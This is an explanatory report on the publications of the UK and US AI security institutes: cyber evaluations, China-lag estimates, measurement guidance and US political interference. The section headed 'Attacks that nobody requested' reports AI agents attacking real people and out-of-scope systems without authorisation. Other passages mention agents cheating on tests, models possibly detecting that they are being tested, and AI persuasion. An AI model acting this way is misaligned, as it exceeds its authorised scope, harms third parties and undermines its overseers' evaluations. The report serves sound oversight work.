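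In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. That second judgement goes beyond the test and rests on what the NCSC knows about real networks, many of which may be less secure than the simulated one.

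### Attacks that nobody requested

In all these tests, the institute asked the models to attack. At least three of its 2026 reports cover attacks it hadn't asked for. An August report and an October follow-up concern an accident in one of the institute's tests, and a September report describes a deliberate experiment.

In late July the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the test systems and stopped the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The investigators found no resulting harm outside the test, but wrote that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

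GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one run, so the other nine runs with misbehavior must have been Mythos 5's. That means Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

But they weren't independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to the agent unless it went out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. The 21% and 3% figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models. The evidence better supports the finding that a leading model can act this way without anyone suggesting it, and sometimes did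 so even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic planned to examine the Mythos 5 run records itself, according to its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*.

For its September report, the institute deliberately tested for such conduct in a simulation that touched no live systems. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, each had at least 48. At 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol three, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

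The difference is probably real, then, but its meaning is less clear. GPT-5.5 might have completed none of these attacks because it behaved better, or because it was too weak to succeed. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked. A misunderstanding that the test encouraged could explain some of the attacks, but not all of them, because GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the institute rewrote its instructions to limit the task to listed, local systems.

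The institute's main reservation was that the model may have detected that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. This could raise the figure if the model attacked more freely because it treated nothing as real, or lower it if the model held back because it treated the exercise as a test of its conduct. As in the other tests, the institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so the figures don't apply to the public version.

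### Security and loss of control

Since the renaming, the UK institute has published at least seven reports on its own about named American models, including its two investigations of the July accident. Three are about hacking ability, one is about misalignment, and three are about models attacking targets they weren't supposed to attack. The last four concern loss of control, which neither of the 2024 joint reports covered in a separate section. The institute's work therefore extends beyond criminals and hostile states, despite its new name. Kyle's letter of February 2025, in which he told Parliament that risks from the models themselves could not be ignored, described this work more accurately than his press release did.

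The institute also continued related work without naming models in its summaries. Its 2026 posts include studies of whether models would sabotage safety research, whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and how well companies' internal monitors catch misbehaviour.

Still, the security framing may have influenced which kinds of misbehaviour are reported with a model's name. The September report measures misconduct as cyberattacks. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC described models' unsanctioned actions as a reason to follow established cyber security practice. A model can also do harm by flattering its users. The institute published a study of flattery in April 2026, but the summary names no model.

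The dominance of cyber tests also has more ordinary possible explanations. The institute can score a hacking test automatically and report how often a model succeeded without revealing how. Hacking is also where it saw models improve fastest in 2026, when its estimates of how long their abilities took to double fell to a few months. Ministers and companies wanted to know about Mythos in particular. Any of these could have led to much the same list of reports even if the institute had kept its old name.

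Biology is the clearest gap in the British reports on named American models, none of which has biological or chemical results in its title or summary. The UK government announced in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work, but it pooled the results and did not name any models.

Before it was renamed, the institute withheld its biology findings from both joint reports. It does not appear to have published a biology score for a named American model under either name.

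## The joint test of Kimi K3 and the estimates of China's lag

The two institutes assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in their third joint report, dated 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, but much worse than the leading American models. Between May and July, three organisations estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the leaders. The US center estimated about eight months, the UK institute four to seven, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, four. The estimates differ mostly because the organisations compared different models and subjects and counted the months differently.

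### Testing a model before its weights were public

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the trained parameters, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The timing matters because a company can still repair or withdraw a model that runs only on servers it controls. AISI pointed out in its July post on open-weight models that once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and nobody can take the copies back.

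Testing so early limited what the institutes could do. They wrote that they had run "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and gave no details. Because the weights were still private, they almost certainly had to use the model on servers someone else controlled. Both normally avoid using a developer's own service. The US center ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, and the UK institute used providers other than the developers for the open-weight models in its July post. If Moonshot could see the institutes' requests, it could have collected their private test questions.

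That would explain why they relied on ExploitBench, which is public. Their other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that the UK institute keeps private. But the best American models were already close to mastering it, so the institutes had less to lose by exposing it.

The institutes tested the closed American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help an attacker could get from each one. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, while the public versions of the American models have their filters on. A criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, though the institutes did not test this.

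### Browser exploits and a simulated network

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, or exploits. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns partial credit for steps such as reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory at will, and taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. Because the model is given the flaws, the benchmark does not test whether it can find new ones.

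The table's figures come from the institutes, except the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench score** | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| **Tasks with arbitrary code execution** | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| **Average step reached on The Last Ones** | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

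The middle row is the clearest evidence of a gap. If the 41 tasks were independent attempts, a model that succeeded more than about 9% of the time would be very unlikely to fail them all. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. According to TechInformed, ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities. If they all count equally, the 41 tasks have 656 possible points, and Kimi K3 earned about 50 more than GLM-5.2. But a model that gets stuck early on a flaw also loses the later points for that flaw, so the evidence is closer to 41 independent results than to 656.

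Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It seems to be the first open-weight model to do so, since the four models that the institutes listed as having solved it earlier were all closed. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 did clearly worse than the best American model, which succeeded in seven of ten attempts, but chance could easily explain the difference from Mythos Preview's three in ten in April.

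The institutes placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the latest American models, and the gap can be estimated in months from the UK institute's earlier results on the same network. Kimi K3's 17 steps were slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model a little over five months older. If the measure is completing the network at least once, Kimi K3 is just over three months behind Mythos Preview.

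Kimi K3 looked stronger on general benchmarks. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself reported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also ranked third on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The Decoder suggested that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could explain the contrast. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of them. The explanation is plausible, but the weak cyber results are poor evidence for the accusation because developers choose which benchmarks to report and may train with them in mind, which would produce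 a similar contrast without distillation.

### An overall score from 41 tasks

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score, using the US center's method of estimating ability from many tasks of varying difficulty. They warned that this score has a wider margin of error than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each task is either passed or failed, and the model has probability p of passing it. The standard error of the model's estimated ability is then about

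1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks).

Testers learn nothing from a task that the model always passes or always fails, so it adds nothing to the sum. A task adds the most, 0.25, when the model passes it half the time. Forty-one tasks can add at most 10.25, which gives a standard error of 0.31. On the center's scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of success, that is 54 points, which makes the 95% margin about 106 points either way. Adding 285 tasks, as many as there are in the center's set of hacking challenges, could reduce the margin to about 38 points.

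American models gained about 58 points a month on the center's general scale between the releases of GPT-5 and V4 Pro. If cyber scores rise at a similar pace, a margin of 106 points equals almost two months of progress in either direction. Partial credit on ExploitBench would narrow the margin somewhat, while tasks too hard for Kimi K3 would widen it.

The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that a model is unusually bad at attacking browsers but better at other kinds of hacking. A single browser benchmark can't reveal this, even with more flaws. The result on The Last Ones helps because that is a different kind of test, and it also puts Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models.

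AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on its full set of cyber tasks once the weights were public. NIST updated the joint report on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights were due, but the overall score was still based on one benchmark. In late October, AISI's list of posts showed no retest. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for part of that time, which may be the reason.

### How the report differs from those of 2024

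| | Joint reports of 2024 | Kimi K3 report |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Anthropic and OpenAI (US) | Moonshot AI (China) |
| **Access** | Early access from the developer | No arrangement with the developer mentioned |
| **Subjects** | Four for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three for o1 | Cyber only |
| **Authorship** | Separate chapters by each institute | One text, without saying who ran which test |
| **Published** | 28 and 13 days after release | 7 days after release, 4 days before the weights were due |
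| **Status** | Full technical reports | "Preliminary" web page |

The institutes thanked nobody at Moonshot and did not mention sending it their findings. This isn't proof that they had no contact.

They also did not name the leading American models and published only their average results. Shen (2026) pointed out the omission in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Six days earlier, the US center had named the American models in its GLM-5.2 report, where Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench. The 76% average must therefore include at least one stronger model, probably Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

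Because of this omission, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's model is better at building exploits, or exactly how old the models ahead of Kimi K3 are. The institutes gave no reason for it. The developers may have asked for it, or American officials may have preferred it, since the White House had reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments. The UK institute named American models in its own reports before and after this one, so the omission more likely came from the American side.

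### Three estimates of the lag

The UK institute treats the lag as time to prepare. If closed models gain a dangerous skill first, defenders can use the time before an open-weight model catches up to fix weaknesses, often with help from the closed models. A general estimate of China's lag doesn't necessarily measure how much time defenders have, because hacking is only one skill.

| | US center | UK institute | Epoch AI |
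|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 1 May 2026 | July 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| **Models that trail** | Leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 |
| **Models that lead** | Leading American models | Leading closed models | Leading models of any kind |
| **Subject** | Five domains, including cyber | Cyber | General ability |
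| **Method** | Distance between two trend lines | Age of the closed model with similar results | Time since the leading model was last not clearly better |
| **Estimate** | About 8 months | 4–7 months | 4 months |

The UK figure is a range that combines different results, not an average. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

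V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. V4 Pro's lag there must have been more than seven months, so the headline range leaves out its worst result. Including that result brings the British finding for V4 Pro closer to the American one. AISI gave the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them, and noted that a model may stall because it can't keep track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

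AISI also reported that the gap had narrowed. Its earlier estimate, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, was six to ten months. The narrowing is plausible, but the 2025 estimate comes from internal tests that AISI has summarised only as a range, and that range overlaps with the new one. AISI also cautioned that open-weight models had yet to match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

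Price also affects the comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4 Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. Repetition won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but on tasks it solves some of the time, comparing models on equal numbers of attempts overstates how much the lag protects defenders.

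### Turning a gap into months

The US center estimates China's lag at eight months and Epoch estimates it at four, which is the largest apparent disagreement among the estimates. Applying their two counting rules to the same case removes much of the difference.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To pass this test, the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the comparisons that Epoch made by resampling its data. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

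Epoch also counts the lag from the day a better model appears, not from the release of the model that the open-weight one has matched. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 points on the index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Even under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 is only about five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, but more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's.

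The US center had likewise found V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5. Epoch's table has no score for V4 Pro, and its other scores have margins of several points, so the comparison is approximate. But the two organisations put strong Chinese models of April 2026 at about the same level and used different methods to convert that level into months of lag.

Epoch AI's own figures give a longer lag if they are treated more like the center's trend lines. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and the leading models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by the yearly gain gives a lag of about seven months. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, gives a lag of six to nine and a half months, a range that includes the center's estimate.

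Both ways of counting are valid. Counting from the closed model's release shows how old a model users could replace with an open-weight one. Defenders need the date when a dangerous ability first appeared, so their estimate depends on which ability they choose in advance.

### Is there anything left for slant to explain?

The Decoder wrote of CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation that the US center "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasted CAISI's picture of a widening gap with Artificial Analysis's index, which showed a roughly constant one. In its text, CAISI claimed only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months. Other testers also disagree on whether the gap is widening, since Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four while the UK institute's cyber estimate fell.

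There are two better checks on the center's figures. One is from Epoch AI, an independent group, which compared American and Chinese models rather than open and closed ones. It found that the Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is within a month of the center's estimate, although it covers a longer period.

The other check is GLM-5.2, which both institutes tested on cyber tasks. The US center judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, and the UK institute found the same on its short tasks. This comparison is an obvious place to look for signs that the center skewed its measurements to make Chinese models look weak, and it shows none.

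Estimates of GLM-5.2's general ability still differ somewhat. The center likened it to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. The choice of tests could explain the difference. The center uses some private benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

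Slant is easier to find in what the center publishes than in its measurements. The Kimi K3 report showed that a Chinese model's safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting attacks, but not how well the American models' safeguards worked, because the institutes had switched those off.

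## Trend reports, studies and measurement guidance

Most of what the two institutes publish is about AI models in general or how to test them. The UK institute has published more of this work since its renaming, but its general findings increased mainly in 2026, when it also published more reports on named models. Its main general report pools results from more than 30 models without identifying the model behind each result. Since June 2025, the US center has published more on measurement than on named models.

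### Counting the posts

On 26 October 2026, AISI's list of blog posts had 97 entries. The table sorts them by title and summary.

| | Feb–Dec 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test results for named models** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Other findings on models, safeguards or users** | 4 | 7 | 17 |
| **Methods, tools and guidance** | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| **Plans, partnerships and other news** | 9 | 9 | 6 |
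| **Total** | 23 | 33 | 41 |

Sorting the posts takes some judgement, and perhaps ten could move to a neighbouring row. The two posts on the July 2026 accident are in the second row. The list leaves out papers that appear only on the institute's research pages.

General output grew, but the renaming doesn't explain the growth well. The growth in 2025 was mostly in methods and tools, and the institute had already published two posts of this kind in the six weeks before it changed its name, about the same monthly rate as in the rest of the year. All seven general findings from 2025 came out on or after 30 September, more than seven months after the renaming. General work didn't displace reports on named models, since both increased in 2026 and only news about the institute itself declined.

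The American record is too patchy for a table. NIST's list of the center's news had 21 entries in June 2026, but about half were from before the renaming, so it shows no clear growth. The list also omits some publications. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* has four posts, all on measurement or on testing AI agents and their security. Those posts and three numbered guidance documents bring the total to at least seven general publications since the renaming, compared with five reports on named models, including the joint one on Kimi K3.

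### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. Until then, it had "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies", according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025, on subjects including hacking, biology and emotional dependence. It names some companies' safety techniques but does not link the institute's own test results to any company or model. AISI wrote that the aim was to show trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

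The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. On 11 tests from RepliBench, the institute's benchmark of whether models can copy themselves, the top success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. The institute also compared the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a way round the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second.

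Pooling lets readers see changes over two years, which the separate reports of 2024 could not show reliably. It probably also made the biology results easier to publish. The institute had withheld its biology findings from both joint reports of 2024, but it disclosed one in the pooled report. People without a scientific background who had an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.) The institute had also published chemistry and biology results in May 2024, when it identified the models only by colour, so the models' anonymity seems to affect whether such results are published more than the institute's name does.

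Because the models are not named, outsiders cannot check a claim about a particular one. A hospital choosing between two AI products cannot tell which one's safeguards took ten minutes to break, and a developer that advertises strong safeguards could have made either. Many of the charts also show only the best result so far, so their lines can never go down. The 2025 charts therefore gave readers little sign of something the institute disclosed in a later post: newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

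### Doubling times and 80% reliability

The Trends Report estimates that the length of hacking tasks a model can complete doubles about every eight months. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which the institute estimated by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and relying on experts' guesses for the rest. It then worked out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

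A model's "80% time horizon" is the task length at which it should succeed four times in five. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon was 16 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model solves 80% of all hacking tasks, or that it is reliable in the everyday sense. A common form of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how sharply success falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^b = 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

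In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both levels of reliability. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months at 80% reliability, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Part of the drop from eight months to 4.7 may come from the choice of period, because the Trends Report's chart goes back to 2023, before the faster growth began.

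The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the institute calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

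The results for the two newest models are much harder to turn into a trend. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. But a model that can solve only 80% of such tasks would still have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of being able to solve six chosen at random. The institute was right to leave open whether the two models had started a faster trend.

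### How much computing the model may use

The institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and the estimates depend heavily on this limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' 80% horizon from about two hours to 14 hours and makes the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper. The steeper trend would divide the doubling time by 1.6, reducing it from 4.7 months to about 2.9, if both figures were based on the same models.

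The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. The institute's longest task in May took 12 hours, so the figure exceeds anything it tested unless it had since added longer tasks. The direction is still clear, because models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least ten million tokens.

The underlying study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covers much more than hacking. Its main experiment tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The researchers gave the models large token budgets, let them summarise earlier work when they ran short of memory, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right. The study also reused the institute's earlier hacking results, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

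| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
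| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The study's software gains are smaller than the roughly 25% reported in the institute's July post, mainly because the two start from different budgets. The post starts from one million tokens, while the study starts from the most that testers normally allow, which is already a lot for software. The FrontierMath figure is less solid than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems and a gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two problems.

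The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised a model's score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and by nine when it wasn't. A person with a hard question usually has nobody to confirm the answer, so the 25-point gain is a poor guide to everyday use. Immediate feedback is more realistic for hacking, since an intruder generally knows when a break-in has worked.

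These results also affect how to read the institute's reports about named models, because a single score at a low limit can understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, and so understate the gap between them. The study gives results by model, though its title and abstract don't name any. The summaries on the institute's blog therefore make it seem to name fewer models than it does.

### Persuasion and the limits of "security"

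In June 2026, researchers at the UK institute, Oxford and two other universities released a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) on whether AI is more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

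The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but it closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed.

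The likely reason is the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. But the limits changed both the length and the speed of the messages, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper's summary describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more precise, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 pence.

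When the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, as had any effect on donations in the last experiment.

Whether this study belongs in a security institute depends on how broadly one reads "security", and it would look out of place if the word meant only weapons and hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams, covert influence campaigns and AI systems that win over their human overseers. Fraud is on the government's 2025 list of risks, and Kyle's letter asked the institute to consider risks from the models themselves. An experiment on charity donations is further from these subjects, but it measures the same skill a fraudster would use, and the study fits the remit if one accepts that argument.

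Since the renaming, the institute has also published work on whether chatbots mislead voters and whether they admit to being AI. The Trends Report includes a survey of 2,028 people, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. Bias, which the government did rule out, isn't mentioned in any title or summary on the institute's list, before or after the renaming.

### American guidance on measurement

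The US center's general work is more technical and contains fewer findings about what models can do. The most mathematical example is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026, NIST AI 800-3), which covers how certain a benchmark score is. It distinguishes two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind.

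The difference changes the margin of error. If a benchmark has n questions and the model tries each one K times, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is about

√((B + W/K) / n).

Here B is the variation in the model's true success rate from question to question, and W is the average variation between attempts at the same question. B does not contribute to the standard error of benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed. Suppose a model always solves the same 18 of 40 hacking challenges and always fails the rest. Its score of 45% is exact for those 40. As an estimate for similar challenges, the score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which further attempts at the same 40 would not reduce.

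The error bars in the British Trends Report come from a simple formula of the kind the American paper examines. They are appropriate for claims about similar tasks but wider than necessary for claims about only the tasks the institute used.

Keller and colleagues tried a more elaborate statistical model on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. It also shows patterns that can't be seen in averages. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the paper, describes two sets of questions, one about tables and one about logic, on which some models averaged about 83%. On the table questions, a model tended to get the same question right or wrong every time, while on the logic questions its answers varied more between attempts.

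Six months after its renaming, CAISI could still publish an unflattering detail about a named American model, at least as an example in a guidance document about methods. In December 2025 it described how AI agents cheat in its tests, for instance by looking up the answer online. It found three such cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 40 challenges of Cybench, one for o3, and none for the other models it examined, including two from DeepSeek. CAISI ran some models more often than others, so these counts can't be used to rank the models.

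The other documents contain advice or ask for it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models. NIST AI 800-4, a report published in March 2026, covers monitoring AI systems after release. It draws on three workshops and a review of earlier research, and sorts the obstacles to monitoring into gaps, barriers and open questions. People consulted for the report repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents. These documents don't measure how well any model performs, but they may help companies and agencies improve their own tests.

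This work fits the word "standards" in the center's new name, but the old institute did it too. NIST's list includes two drafts of developer guidance from before the renaming.

### A chemistry test with a long history

DualChem, Scale AI's October 2026 chemistry benchmark, comes from a partnership that Scale and the center announced four months before the renaming. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

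DualChem uses ambiguous requests, whereas earlier tests mostly used plainly harmful ones. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, and whether it becomes more cautious as the danger rises and the benefit falls.

The models did not show that pattern, and they often differed from the experts on how serious a question was. These findings are more useful than the average score because they reflect judgement as well as knowledge of chemistry. FedScoop's account pools the results and names no model, so it has the same drawback as the British Trends Report. Because Scale keeps the questions private, outsiders can't check whether the experts judged the risks sensibly.

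### The international network

The two institutes also work on methods through an international network. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and first met in San Francisco late that year. By February 2026, according to AISI, it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits both "safety", which the two governments had dropped, and "security", which the British had chosen. Measurement may have been the subject that all the members could still agree on.

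The network's best-known activity is joint testing, which included a 2024 trial on Meta's Llama. In July 2025, the UK institute reported on a later exercise that tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The stated aim was to improve test methods, and the summary does not name the models tested. In early 2026, the network published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, which NIST also announced. Members met again in Seoul that July.

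The scores in the institutes' reports are hard to compare, a weakness that common practices could address. CAISI's separate list of research questions includes how to report uncertainty, choose a human baseline, and rank models fairly. Governments can also share this kind of work easily, because it doesn't require any company's consent or embarrass any company. The US announced the network's practices during the 19 months in which the two institutes published no joint report on a model.

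## The 2026 halt in US publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. No written instruction is public, and no named official has confirmed that one was given. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that put security agencies in charge of testing models' hacking abilities, but it does not forbid the center to publish. The center published two more reports in July, both on Chinese models, and apparently none from then until late November. By that time it had lost two directors and changed its name again.

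The evidence for these events varies in quality. The table gives the best public evidence for each.

| Date (2026) | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | White House removes the center's director | Press reports; only unnamed officials suggest a reason |
| 5 May | Center announces three testing agreements | Official text |
| By 11 May | Announcement disappears from the website | A news agency's own check; only unnamed people give a reason |
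| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Official text |
| By 9 June | Officials tell the center to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed people |
| 17 and 23 July | Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appear | Official text |
| July | The next director resigns | Press reports, repeated by a named congressman |
| By 1 August | Officials finish a framework for testing models | Unnamed White House official |
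| By 8 November | Officials ask the center's staff to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

### A lost director and a missing announcement

The White House asked Collin Burns to resign within days of his taking over the center in April. Some officials thought the cause was the administration's feud with his former employer, Anthropic, according to the Journal's story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes how the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February because the company would not drop limits on military uses of its models. The feud is well documented, but the opinions of unnamed colleagues are weak evidence of why the White House acted.

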